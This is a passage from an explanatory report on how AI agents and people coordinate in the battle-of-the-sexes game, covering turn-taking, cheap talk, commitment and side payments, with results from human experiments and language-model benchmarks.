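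Conflicting preferences appear to make coordination harder. On average, the models matched in 47 percent of GT-HarmBench's battle-of-the-sexes scenarios but succeeded in 80 percent of its pure coordination scenarios. Two coin tosses would match half the time, so the detailed stories in the battle-of-the-sexes scenarios gave the average model no advantage. Individual models ranged from 23 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 68 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model played against itself in these tests. Across all the benchmark's games, pairing different models lowered the average score by 6 points.

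Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested the battle of the sexes more directly. They told 13 models that the other player was the same model, then had each pair play a single round without messages. On their scale, 0 is the payoff of the lowest symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the battle of the sexes, while the small open model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. With the running example's payoffs, those scores would correspond to matching about 72–79 percent and 6 percent of the time. (This is a rough conversion, since the scores also cover games with more than two options.)

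Agents that follow the same rule and use only the payoffs can coordinate at most half the time. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate is higher, so the model must have used some other difference between the players, such as which one the prompt listed first. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the negative scores to copies that reason identically and have no way to break the tie.

In Aharon and colleagues' Bargaining Table, two players have fixed positions on a board with several disks, each worth some number of points. For every disk, each player privately decides who should get it. If they agree, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, each loses a fifth of its value. Each disk is therefore a small battle of the sexes. In the mixed equilibrium, each player would claim a disk worth 1 with probability 6/7, and they would agree only 24 percent of the time. But giving each disk to the nearer player is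 an obvious rule, and so a possible focal point.

GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a player following that rule. Aharon and colleagues matched its choices with those that students had made in an earlier study. The model averaged 28.5 points and the students 32.0, compared with 23.8 and 27.6 when students played both sides. A simple program that claimed every disk scored higher than the model, with 37.5 points, because the students often conceded disks to it, but the students lost 11.1 points against it. Two copies of the program playing each other lost 20.8 points each.

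## Repeated play, turn-taking and stubbornness

Agents that exchange jobs usually meet more than once. If Row and Column fail to match at their first meeting, they lose one job but can still recover in the second round. Repetition also lets them alternate between A and B. Whether two agents end up alternating depends on how each responds to a partner that is following a different plan.

### Turn-taking as an equilibrium

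If both agents follow A in odd rounds and B in even rounds, Row earns 3, 2, 3, 2, Column earns 2, 3, 2, 3, and each averages 2.5. Aumann's coin gives the same average, but turn-taking needs no coin because both agents can already see the round number and use it as the signal. Turn-taking also depends less on luck, since the two totals are equal after every second round.

Turn-taking is an equilibrium of the repeated game. As with the coin, an agent that refused to give way on its partner's turn would get 0 instead of 2. If the partner then kept to the schedule, the agent would not recover the loss later, so neither agent has to threaten punishment.

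Turn-taking in the battle of the sexes survives a last round that both agents know is coming, because the agent whose turn it is to give way still does better by giving way. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma often breaks down in the last round. In the ten-round cooperation games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54 percent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

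However, repetition also adds many more equilibria, so it doesn't settle which one the agents will play. Using A in every round is an equilibrium, and so is any other fixed sequence of matches. Results known as folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum its partner could hold it to, which is 1.2 in this game. Row and Column could even take turns for two rounds and deliberately mismatch in every third, averaging 1.67 each, if each expected the other to punish any departure from this wasteful pattern.

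Turn-taking has two versions, because either agent can go first. Going first is worth 1 extra point over an odd number of rounds and nothing over an even number, so very little conflict of interest remains. But the agents still have to follow the same version. If both open with their own favourite and then alternate, Row plays A, B, A, B while Column plays B, A, B, A, and they never match. The same happens if both open with the other's favourite. A message before the first round could settle the order, but the agents considered so far cannot communicate.

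### The first match as a precedent

In *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller proposed a way to begin without a shared schedule. They studied players who have the same interests but no common names for their actions, so nothing distinguishes one way of matching from another. Such players can choose at random until they match, then treat that match as a precedent.

If Row and Column each choose A or B with even odds, they match with probability one half in each round. On average, the first match comes in the second round, after one mismatch. Only one pair in 32 would still be unmatched after five rounds. Over ten rounds, agents that randomise until they match and then take turns can expect 22.5 points each, compared with an average of 25 if they matched in every round. Two agents that always choose their own favourites get 0.

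Unlike Crawford and Haller's players, Row and Column have a reason to disagree about what the precedent means. After a match on A, Row would like to keep using A, while Column would like to switch to B and start taking turns. If each acts on its preferred reading, Row stays on A, Column alternates, and they match every second round. Row then averages 1.5 per round and Column averages 1.

How long the agents take to reach their first match also depends on what that match commits them to. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance of another round after each one, so they play 100 rounds on average. If the first match fixes the convention for good, the agent that gives way loses a point in every later round, so both have a strong reason to hold out.

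Let r be the probability that each agent insists on its favourite while they are still unmatched, and let V be what each can then expect, measured per round. Insisting pays 3 with probability 1 − r and otherwise leads to another try worth 0.99V. Giving way pays 2 with probability r and otherwise also leads to another try. The agents are willing to randomise only if these are equal:

3(1 − r) + 0.99rV = 2r + 0.99(1 − r)V

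Setting V equal to each side gives r = 0.98 and V = 2.00. Each agent insists 98 percent of the time, and the first match would take about 26 rounds on average if the relationship lasted that long.

If the first match only starts a cycle of turn-taking, the agent that gives way gets its favourite in the next round, so an agent gains very little by holding out. The same calculation gives r = 0.53, and the agents match almost as quickly as they would with even odds.

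| How the agents play | Expected total for each |
|---|---|
| Take turns from the first round | 250 |
| Randomise until they match, then take turns | 248 |
| Randomise until they match, then keep that convention | 200 |
| Play the mixed equilibrium in every round | 120 |
| Always insist | 0 |

Agents that expect the first match to be permanent have an expected payoff of 200 each, which is no more than either would get by conceding at once to a partner that always insists. The losses from delay cancel whatever they might have gained by holding out. Expecting to take turns therefore helps even before any turns have been taken, because it gives agents less reason to hold out over the first match.

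### Stubborn and flexible partners

An agent can also use the same fixed plan with every partner. The table compares three such plans by their long-run averages. A follower here predicts its partner's next move and makes the same one. The two turn-takers agree on who goes first.

| | Column insists on B | Column takes turns | Column follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row insists on A** | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1 | 3, 2 |
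| **Row takes turns** | 1, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Row follows** | 2, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | Depends on how they start |

Insisting is the best plan against a follower but a poor one against an agent that keeps taking turns whatever happens. A persistent turn-taker therefore gives its partner a reason to be fair, but if the partner is rigid, the turn-taker earns 1 when it could have earned 2 by giving in. A stubborn partner can take advantage of followers, as it can of the norm-adaptive policies described earlier.

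### How people play

People often learn to take turns without help. In *Learning to Alternate*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) had 20 pairs of people play 40 rounds at the California Institute of Technology. When both players chose the same option, the one who favoured it earned 15 and the other earned 9. When they chose different options, neither earned anything. Players could also choose values between the two options, which paid what a random mixture would have paid on average. By the last four rounds, 40 percent of the pairs were alternating, 30 percent had settled on one option, and 30 percent were doing neither. On average, pairs that settled on one option began doing so in about the sixth round, and pairs that alternated began in about the eighth.

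Arifovic and Ledyard then varied the payoffs and what the players knew, with about 20 pairs in each condition. In the unequal version, one player earned 20 from their preferred match and 9 from the less preferred one, while the other player's corresponding payoffs were 17 and 10.

| Payoffs | What players knew | Settled on one option | Alternated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both players' payoffs | 30% | 40% | 30% |
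| Unequal | Both players' payoffs | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Equal | Only their own | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Unequal | Only their own | 65% | 5% | 30% |

Alternation was less common when players couldn't see each other's payoffs. Each condition had too few pairs for the exact percentages to mean much, but in the last condition only one pair alternated, and they didn't start until the eighteenth round.

When pairs did alternate, one player typically began with the plan already in mind and the other caught on. Simulations by Arifovic and Ledyard suggest why this is easier than both players starting with the plan. Their simulated players kept a stock of plans up to two rounds long and favoured those that would have paid well against the partner's past choices. With equal payoffs, only 5 percent of pairs ended up alternating if neither player started with a plan to alternate, compared with 91 percent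 if one did and 61 percent if both did. The figure was lower when both did because each opened with its own favourite, and they kept mismatching until one player's timing shifted.

Other laboratories have found more turn-taking. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, cite an experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues in which people took turns in more than 80 percent of repeated games. They also cite mismatch rates as high as 60 percent when people play a single round, so repetition helps people coordinate. Arifovic and Ledyard's figure may be lower partly because they sought participants with little experience of games that reward turn-taking.

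These results come mostly from symmetric games, in which alternating is both fair and efficient. Romero and Zhang tested games in which it isn't. In one, the first player got 20 from its favourite match and the second player got 10 from the other, while whoever gave way got nothing. Always choosing the first match gives the largest total. Simple alternation gives both players the same number of turns, but the first player averages 10 per round and the second averages 5. Equal earnings require two rounds of the second match for every round of the first.

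When 144 students played games with this kind of conflict in changing pairs, they coordinated in fewer than half of the cases. Most of those who succeeded equalised their earnings or compromised between equality and efficiency, and very few chose the outcome with the largest total earnings. Students who began with the symmetric game were more likely to carry simple alternation into the unequal games, while those who began with the most unequal game were more likely to equalise earnings. Successful turn-taking can therefore give two players the same habit, but players with different histories may bring different habits to the same game.

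### GPT-4 and an alternating partner

The best-known test of language models in this game used models that have since been retired. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play ten rounds with one another and with simple programs. When both players chose the same option, the player who favoured it scored 10 and the other scored 7. The prompt contained the rules and the results of all earlier rounds.

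One program alternated between the two options, starting with its partner's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched the program in only five. It earned 50 points but could have earned 85 by alternating too. GPT-4 could gain nothing by holding out, because the program's schedule was fixed, whereas a different partner might have conceded.

When Akata and colleagues changed the option labels, the order of the options, the currency and the cover story, GPT-4 still matched its partner in half the rounds. Varying the payoffs changed which option it kept choosing, but didn't make it alternate.

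GPT-4 had detected the pattern. When the researchers asked it, as a player, to predict the program's next choice, it predicted correctly from the fifth round onwards. When they showed it the same game as an outside observer, it did so from the third. When they asked it to predict the program's choice before making its own, it began to alternate from the fifth round, and its match rate rose from 50 to 80 percent.

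Predicting first made GPT-4 more of a follower than a turn-taker. Paired with an ordinary copy of GPT-4, the version that predicted first matched in nine or ten rounds out of ten, but almost always on the ordinary copy's favourite. Two copies that both predicted first matched in every round, always on the first player's favourite. When the alternating program was the first player and the predicting version was the second, they matched in only 30 percent of rounds. All the rates are multiples of 10 percent, which suggests that each pairing played only one ten-round game, so the figures are imprecise.

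Two copies of the alternating program did worst of all. Each courteously opened with the other's favourite, and they mismatched in all ten rounds.

Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people to play GPT-4 and told them their partner might be a person or a machine. About half played the ordinary version, and the rest played a version prompted to predict their move before choosing its own. People coordinated more often with the predicting version and earned about 0.7 points more per round. They were also more likely to think they had played another person. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same prompt raised cooperation slightly but left people's scores about the same.

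### Twenty-five newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality* (April 2026) repeats this kind of test on a much larger scale, with 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. The games include two versions of the battle of the sexes with the same payoffs of 10 and 7. The paper's main finding on coordination is that the models are much alike, with scores between 0.62 and 0.85.

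Those scores are the share of rounds in which the players' choices matched, pooled over six games. Only two of the six are versions of the battle of the sexes. Two are stag hunts, one is a focal-point game, and one is matching pennies, in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. When both play matching pennies well, their choices match half the time, so a high score in that game doesn't indicate coordination.

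The paper gives no separate figure for the battle of the sexes, although its public dataset contains the individual games. The pooled score alone is weak evidence of how well a model does in that game. Suppose a model scored 0.74 overall, the six games counted equally, and matching pennies contributed 0.5. If the model always matched in the stag hunts and the focal-point game, it would have matched in only 47 percent of rounds in the battle of the sexes, which is worse than tossing coins. If it matched in two-thirds of rounds in those other games, the figure for the battle of the sexes would be 97 percent.

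Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another five times in each game. The nine frontier models played only fixed programs, once per program. The three programs specific to the battle of the sexes were one that always chose the model's favourite option, one that always chose the other option, and one that alternated. A model that always chose its favourite would match these in 100, 0 and 50 percent of rounds, an average of 50 percent. Results against such programs can show whether a model adapts, but not what happens when both players can adapt.

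### What a convergence theorem promises

If agents learn from experience, one might expect them to reach an equilibrium eventually, whoever built them. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves a result of this kind for endlessly repeated games in which every player sees every action. The proof relies on three main assumptions:

- Each agent gives some probability, from the start, to the strategy its partner is really using. Economists call this a grain of truth.
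- Each agent considers a finite list of partner strategies, and play eventually rules out all those on the list that would call for a different response.
- Each agent's own play eventually becomes close to a best reply to what it believes.

Under these conditions, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays there. Kang's agents can draw one partner strategy at random from their current beliefs and plan against it instead of calculating exact best replies, because the draws matter less as the beliefs settle.

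The grain of truth is a substantial requirement. Suppose Row and Column each begin by insisting on their preferred convention, and each assumes that its partner will repeat its last choice. Both switch, mismatch again, and switch back. This could continue forever, because neither considers that its partner might be responding to it.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Always using A, always using B and either version of turn-taking would all satisfy it. Play can therefore converge and still leave one company's agent giving way in every round.

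Kang tested three ways for Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from Alibaba, to choose its actions. In the first, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the partner's next action and then chose, as in the experiment with GPT-4. In the third, it picked the partner's likely strategy from a list, and a program simulated several possible plans against that strategy and chose the best. Both players in a run used the same method, and each method had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. The scores cover rounds 190 to 200.

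| What counted as success | Direct choice | Predict, then choose | Infer and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The strategy named in the prompt, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs learned during play | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The strategy named in the prompt, payoffs learned during play | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |

In the battle of the sexes, "any equilibrium" means any match, so all three methods learned to match. They did better than GPT-4 did against the alternating program, but they had a partner that could adapt and far more rounds to learn.

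In the other rows, the prompt described one particular pair of strategies and told each copy of the model to expect its partner to follow it, so these results aren't evidence that the model selects turn-taking for itself. In the running example, this would be like both companies agreeing on a schedule and writing it into their agents' instructions. Kang presents the result as a test of whether agents can carry out a strategy once they have favourable beliefs about their partner. It is also unclear whether the strategy was turn-taking in this game, because Kang describes both turn-taking and sticking to one option as suitable equilibria, and the main text doesn't specify which of them the prompt named.

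The scores of zero are also odd, because a pair that always used the same option would agree with a turn-taking schedule about half the time and score around 50 percent. With payoffs learned during play, pairs using the two simpler methods chose the same option as each other in every scored round, but never the option named for that round. They must have settled on the opposite option or taken turns in the opposite order.

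Kang attributes the simpler methods' failures to short-sightedness, since an agent that looks only one round ahead doesn't consider the later rewards of cooperating now. That is a good explanation for the prisoner's dilemma, where the simpler methods also scored 0 when payoffs were known. It doesn't fit the battle of the sexes, in which an agent that correctly predicts its partner's next choice always does best to match it. Even a short-sighted agent can take turns if it expects its partner to. The simpler methods lacked the right expectation here, even though the prompt had supplied one.

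### Copies and strangers

Most of the recent evidence of successful coordination in this game comes from models playing copies of themselves, which makes Kang's assumptions much easier to satisfy. Both copies had the same list of strategies, so each was likely to find its partner's strategy on its own list. Agents from different developers might have lists that don't overlap, or no list.

Different pairs can also score perfectly in self-play while following different conventions, as with the separate training runs described earlier. If agents from two such pairs met, the outcome would depend on whether at least one of them adapted and the other gave it time to do so. Runs that start both copies afresh don't test this.

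Self-play isn't always the easier test, though. Copies can fail to coordinate because they behave identically, as the two courteous alternating programs did, and a partner with a different habit may break the tie. Arifovic and Ledyard's simulated players did best when only one of them had a plan. Self-play results are therefore not even a reliable upper limit on how well systems from different developers will coordinate.

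Akata and colleagues paired models from different developers, and the results depended heavily on which model played which side. Llama 2, from Meta, chose the same option in every round whichever side it was on. The two models matched in all ten rounds when that option was GPT-4's favourite, but in none when they swapped sides, because GPT-4 kept choosing its new favourite. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 matched in five rounds with GPT-4 as the first player and in two with the sides reversed.

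Current models may well adapt better, and the games among the 16 cheaper models in the 2026 dataset could show whether they do. But habits formed with one model may not carry over to its replacement. In that study's cooperation games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 6.3 percent. If turn-taking varied as much between versions, a company that upgraded its agent could lose a working arrangement with its partner even though neither side chose to end it.

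## Announcements, first moves and binding commitments

A single message could settle which of two turn-takers goes first, but not the disagreement over A and B, since Row would use it to argue for A and Column to argue for B. Economists have worked out how much talk still helps in this position by comparing cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody, with commitments that a player cannot take back.

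### One round of announcements

The standard model comes from Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987). Its players are firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them, but Farrell notes that the analysis applies equally to choosing compatibility standards. It may even suit standards better. Rasmusen (2001) points out in *Notes on Item 30* that the entry story needs the unusual assumption that a firm staying out does better if its rival enters than if neither firm does. With conventions this assumption is not unusual, because an agent that gives way gets 2 if the other insists and 0 if the other also gives way.

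In the running example, Row and Column each announce A or B at the same time. If they name the same convention, both follow it. If they name different ones, they disregard the announcements and play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 1.2 to each.

Let s be the probability that each agent announces its own favourite. If Row announces A, it gets 3 when Column also announces A, which has probability 1 − s, and 1.2 otherwise. If Row announces B, it gets 2 when Column announces B, which has probability s, and 1.2 otherwise. Row is willing to randomise only if these are equal:

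3(1 − s) + 1.2s = 2s + 1.2(1 − s)

This gives s = 9/13, or about 69 percent. The announcements agree 43 percent of the time (2 × 9/13 × 4/13), and when they clash, the agents still match by chance 48 percent of the time. Overall, the agents match about 70 percent of the time, up from 48 percent without talk, and each agent's expected payoff rises from 1.2 to about 1.75.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) proposes two tests for whether Column should believe an announcement that does not itself change Row's payoff. A message is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will follow A" passes both tests, because Row gains nothing by misleading Column into a mismatch. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will stay quiet" fails both, because each suspect would like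 the other to believe it and would inform anyway. In theory, talk should therefore help in the battle of the sexes and have no effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

The model also assumes that the players share a language and take an agreed pair of announcements literally. Without that assumption, talk can be useless in any game. If Column ignores every message, Row may as well send random ones, and if Row's messages are random, Column is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd for people who share a language. In *Let's talk it over*, Crawford (2017) re-examined Farrell's model with players who reason only a few steps ahead about each other and found partial support for its assumptions about language.

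### Why more talk doesn't settle it

If the announcements clash, the agents could try again. The calculation is the same, except that a clash now leads to another round of talk, which is worth more than 1.2.

| Rounds of talk available | Chance that each opens with its own favourite | Matches | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 48% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 69% | 70% | 1.75 |
| 2 | 84% | 78% | 1.96 |
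| 3 | 96% | 80% | 2.00 |

Further rounds add almost nothing. The payoff approaches 2 and the match rate approaches 80 percent, but neither ever gets there. (The figures for three rounds are 1.998 and 79.9 percent.)

An agent that concedes gets 2 if the other accepts. Otherwise the conversation continues, which is worth less than 2 to the agent. So an agent that is ever willing to concede cannot expect more than 2. As the value of continuing approaches 2, conceding early gains almost nothing, and both agents start by insisting. More than 38 percent of conversations end without agreement, however many rounds the agents have.

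Farrell and Rabin also report a lower limit on expected payoffs, which Rabin proved in 1994. With enough rounds of talk, in every plausible equilibrium, each player expects at least as much as it would get from the other's favourite match, because at worst it can give up and let the other choose. In the running example, this lower limit is 2, which equals the upper limit in Farrell's model.

For any payoffs a and b, the match rate under unlimited talk approaches 2b/(a + b). When a and b are equal, the game is one of pure coordination and the limit is 100 percent. With payoffs of 4.5 and 0.5, the limit is 20 percent, compared with 18 percent without talk. Talk therefore helps least when the conflict and the loss from mismatching are greatest.

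These limits apply to agents that use talk to argue for their favourites, but Farrell and Rabin describe another use for it. Both players say "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If they say the same word, they play one match, and if they say different words, they play the other. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot influence the result, so the exchange works like a public coin flip and gives Row and Column 2.5 each on average. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would settle on this without prompting. Two developers could build it into their agents, but they would have to agree on the procedure beforehand and ensure that neither agent sees the other's word before sending its own.

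### One speaker or two

If only Row can speak, it announces A, Column has no reason to doubt it, and they match every time. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested this with people who played a single round and could announce their planned action. The match rates below come from *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998).

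| Who could send messages | Matches |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player | 95% |

Agranov, in *Communication in Games*, gives 48 percent for the silent condition, so one round of two-way talk gained either 14 points or only 7. Crawford judges the results very close to what Farrell's theory predicts. (The predictions depend on the payoffs, so 55 and 63 percent shouldn't be compared directly with the 70 and 80 percent worked out above.)

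When only one player could speak, the players almost always matched on the speaker's favourite. The experimenters chose the speaker at random, so both players had an equal chance of getting that advantage. Two companies would have no experimenter to choose for them, and each would want its own agent to be the only speaker, because that role is worth 3 and listening is worth 2.

An outsider could also suggest an outcome. Crawford describes an experiment in which the players could not talk but heard a public, non-binding recommendation. When it pointed to one of three equally good outcomes that gave both players the same payoff, coordination rose from 40 to 98 percent. When it pointed to an unfair outcome, they coordinated only 16 percent of the time. People seem to accept an unequal result more readily from a partner who has announced its own plan than from a third party, although the comparison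 is loose because the games were different.

A recent laboratory test (Guerci 2026, *GT Behaviour*) is too small to add much. Sixteen pairs played for 36 and 12 euros, first in silence and then after exchanging signals. The number of pairs that matched rose from 6 to 9, a difference that could easily be chance. The data neither confirm nor rule out the rise from 37.5 to 49 percent that Farrell's model predicts with these payoffs. Only 20 of the 32 players did what they had signalled, though the model doesn't predict that players will keep to announcements that clashed.

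When players do not know each other's payoffs, talk can also reveal which of them would lose less by giving way. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) gave each player a payoff of 1 for matching on their favourite option and either 0.65 or 0.9 for matching on the other, and only that player knew which. Before choosing, one or both players could report this second payoff.

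About 80 percent of reports were true. This is surprising when only one player can speak, because a speaker who admits to the higher value invites the partner to choose the match the speaker likes less. Payoffs were highest with one speaker, lower with two and lowest when neither player could speak. A single honest report always points to one match, but two honest players with the same value still have no way to break the tie. If every speaker told the truth and every listener followed the report, the average payoff would be about 0.91, compared with 0.67 in the equilibrium with two speakers. The advantage of a single speaker depends on honesty that self-interest doesn't explain, and developers cannot assume that trained agents will be as honest.

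Most of these experiments limited people to a few fixed messages. Agranov reports that in a version with private payoffs, free-form messages raised the match rate to 85 percent, well above the rate with restricted messages. It is still unclear whether free-form messages would help as much when both players know all the payoffs.

### Messages between language models

Language models can talk freely, but doing so didn't help them in the most direct test of this game. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each play the battle of the sexes against itself, for 10 and 7 points. Games lasted one round or ten and were played in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. The prompt made each agent either cooperative or selfish without telling it its partner's type. In half the games, each agent sent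 a message before every round.

Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch to moderate matching. With messages, it improved only slightly and stayed below the level it reached without them. Llama 4 improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. In Vietnamese, however, Llama 4 earned at least as much with messages as without.

In the prisoner's dilemma with messages, Llama 4 cooperated more in Arabic and in most of the English games but less in Vietnamese, while GPT-4o cooperated slightly less in all three languages. Llama 4's results are roughly the reverse of Farrell and Rabin's theory, in which talk should help with A and B and make no difference to the prisoner's dilemma.

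The evidence from the battle of the sexes is thin. Buscemi and colleagues ran 1,420 games of it, compared with 4,320 of the prisoner's dilemma, and they report wide confidence intervals. With payoffs of 10 and 7, Farrell's model predicts that one round of announcements would raise matches from 48 to 71 percent. Each combination of conditions had ten games, so a rise of that size could go undetected. The small samples less easily explain why the average over all conditions didn't go up. Both language models tested are also well behind current ones.

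The agents had room to negotiate, since their messages averaged between about 200 and 700 characters. I suspect some of them talked without settling anything. Two copies of a model may each offer to give way, then read the other's offer and switch back, which leaves them mismatched again. We would need transcripts, not just match rates and message lengths, to tell whether this happened.

Agents from different companies also need a shared channel before they can use any of these methods. If A and B are message formats, an agent that reads only A cannot read a proposal written in B, so the proposal has to be written in a third format that both agents already understand. Plain text is an obvious candidate for language models. The agent must also be able to act on what it reads. A model that agrees to use B cannot do so if the software around it can only produce A.

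### Moving first

Unlike an announcement, a commitment cannot be withdrawn when the two agents' choices conflict. If Row announces A and Column announces B, either can still switch. But if Row's company has released an agent that can use only A, Row cannot switch. Once Column sees this, its best reply is A, which gives Row 3 and Column 2. Column would have got 3 by committing to B first, so each company wants to commit before the other.

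Suppose each agent has one chance to commit to its favourite or wait. If one commits and the other waits, they match on the committed agent's favourite. If both commit, they get 0. If both wait, they play the mixed equilibrium. If each agent commits with probability c, committing gives an expected payoff of 3(1 − c), and waiting gives 2c + 1.2(1 − c). These are equal when c = 9/19, or about 47 percent.

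Each agent's expected payoff is then about 1.58. Half the time, exactly one agent commits and the other follows. Both commit 22 percent of the time, and both wait 28 percent of the time. Overall, they match 63 percent of the time, which is better than with no communication but worse than with one round of talk, because agents can still match after their announcements clash but not after their commitments do.

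Moving first may matter even when the other player can't see the move. Hammond (2007) studies games in which one player moves second without learning what the first player did. In standard theory this is the same as moving simultaneously, but he notes that people in battle of the sexes experiments do not appear to treat it that way. He proposes that both players tacitly understand what the first mover would have announced if it could. On this view, Column might give way just because it knows that Row's company settled its design earlier.

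Ordinarily, a commitment works only if the other side can observe it and believes it will last. Saying "I have committed to A" is cheap talk, and both agents can say it. An agent whose developer has stopped training it is committed in practice, and learning agents tend to yield to such partners. But software is easy to change, so Column's developer may reasonably expect that if it holds out, Row's developer will update Row. That expectation weakens Row's position even if Row's developer is sincere.

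Firms face the same problem with technical standards. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) observe in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that firms that disagree about which technology is better may try to win by arguing for their choice or by committing to it. When several commit, the result is a standards war, in which they compete for early customers and try to persuade everyone else that they will win. The losers are left with investments they cannot use, and customers may put off buying until the outcome is clear. But few firms are as firmly committed as the agents in the calculation. A war over 56K modems ended when both sides adopted a compromise protocol with elements of each technology. A payoff of 0 when both sides commit is therefore too low if the firms can back down, and about right if they cannot.

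### Committees and markets

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) examines the trade-off between talking and committing. In the committee, the parties negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In the market, nobody talks, and coordination succeeds if one party chooses first and the others follow. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee is slower but more likely to coordinate, and that it does better even after allowing for the value of speed.

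The running example shows part of the reason. The table extends the two earlier calculations by giving the agents either several rounds of announcements or several periods in which to commit. If the agents have not settled on a convention by the end, they play the mixed equilibrium.

| Rounds or periods | Talk: matches | Talk: payoff | Commitment: matches | Commitment: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
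| 1 | 70% | 1.75 | 63% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 78% | 1.96 | 70% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.00 | 74% | 1.85 |

With these payoffs, two periods of possible commitment are worth exactly as much as one round of talk. Both methods approach a payoff of 2, but talk does so in fewer rounds. The table leaves out losses from delay, which Farrell and Saloner include. The number of rounds is a poor basis for comparison if a committee takes a year to complete a round of negotiation and a company can release a product in a month.

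Farrell and Saloner also studied a mixture, in which the parties negotiate but any of them may commit at any time. They found that it improves on the pure committee, even though a party that is losing the argument can leave and release its product. The more coordination matters relative to the conflict, the more closely the mixture resembles a committee.

A simpler arrangement suggests why commitment can help. Suppose Row and Column have one round of talk and, if it fails, one chance to commit. The chance to commit raises the value of the fallback from 1.2 to 1.58 and the overall expected payoff from 1.75 to 1.90. A second round of talk instead would raise the overall payoff to 1.96, so this example doesn't reproduce Farrell and Saloner's result. It does show that a chance to commit need not do harm if it comes after talk has failed.

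AI agents will probably face a mixture of announcements and commitments. They can exchange proposals in seconds, while their developers keep releasing products that support one convention or the other. How well they coordinate will depend on whether an agent can truthfully report what its developer has already fixed and what is still negotiable.

### Paying the other side to give way

Unlike talk or commitment, a side payment changes the payoffs. Suppose the agent that gets its favourite convention pays the other 0.5. If they match on A, Row gets 3 − 0.5 and Column gets 2 + 0.5, so each ends up with 2.5. A match on B gives the same result.

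The payment turns the game into pure coordination. One round of simultaneous announcements would produce a match 75 percent of the time, and each further round would halve the remaining failures, so the match rate would no longer be limited to 80 percent.

Payments can also resolve the conflict between fairness standards. In the asymmetric game, where utilitarian and egalitarian agents chose different conventions, Row could pay Column 1.5 out of its 4 after a match on A, leaving each with 2.5. B gives each 2, so A with the payment is better by both standards. This works only if the payoffs are in money or something else one company can transfer to another.

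The agents may instead argue over the price. If each gets 1.2 when they fail to agree, both gain from any division of the total of 5 that gives each more than 1.2. Row would like to pay nothing, and Column would like to receive more than 0.5. An equal split stands out when the game is symmetric, but the two companies' true payoffs will seldom be symmetric, and each company knows only its own.

A promise to pay is also less credible than a promise to follow A, which is self-enforcing. After the match, Row can keep the 0.5. Row could pay in advance, since Column would still do best by following A after taking the money, as long as it expects Row to follow A. A third party could also hold the money until the job is done. Without one of these arrangements, Column has to rely on a contract or on Row's interest in future business.

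Finally, someone must authorise the agent to spend. A company could give its agent a small budget for buying concessions. In the running example the budget would be worth using, because paying 0.5 to secure a match on A leaves Row with more than twice the 1.2 it expects without talk. But partners would soon learn that the agent pays. A company that hardly cares which convention it uses would then have a reason to claim that switching is expensive, and Row has no way to check this.

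## Developers choosing between agent protocols

An agent can use only the conventions its developer has built into it, so the developer often chooses between A and B. Economists who study technical standards treat such choices as a battle of the sexes, and Farrell and Simcoe explain when the comparison holds. If firms want compatible products and agree on which technology is best, they can settle the matter by meeting or by following one firm's lead. If they back different technologies, each still wants compatibility but wants the other firm to switch.

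Their model has three quantities: what compatibility is worth to each firm (2 in the running example), the extra a firm earns when its own technology becomes the standard (1), and what each firm earns if both keep their own technologies (0 so far).

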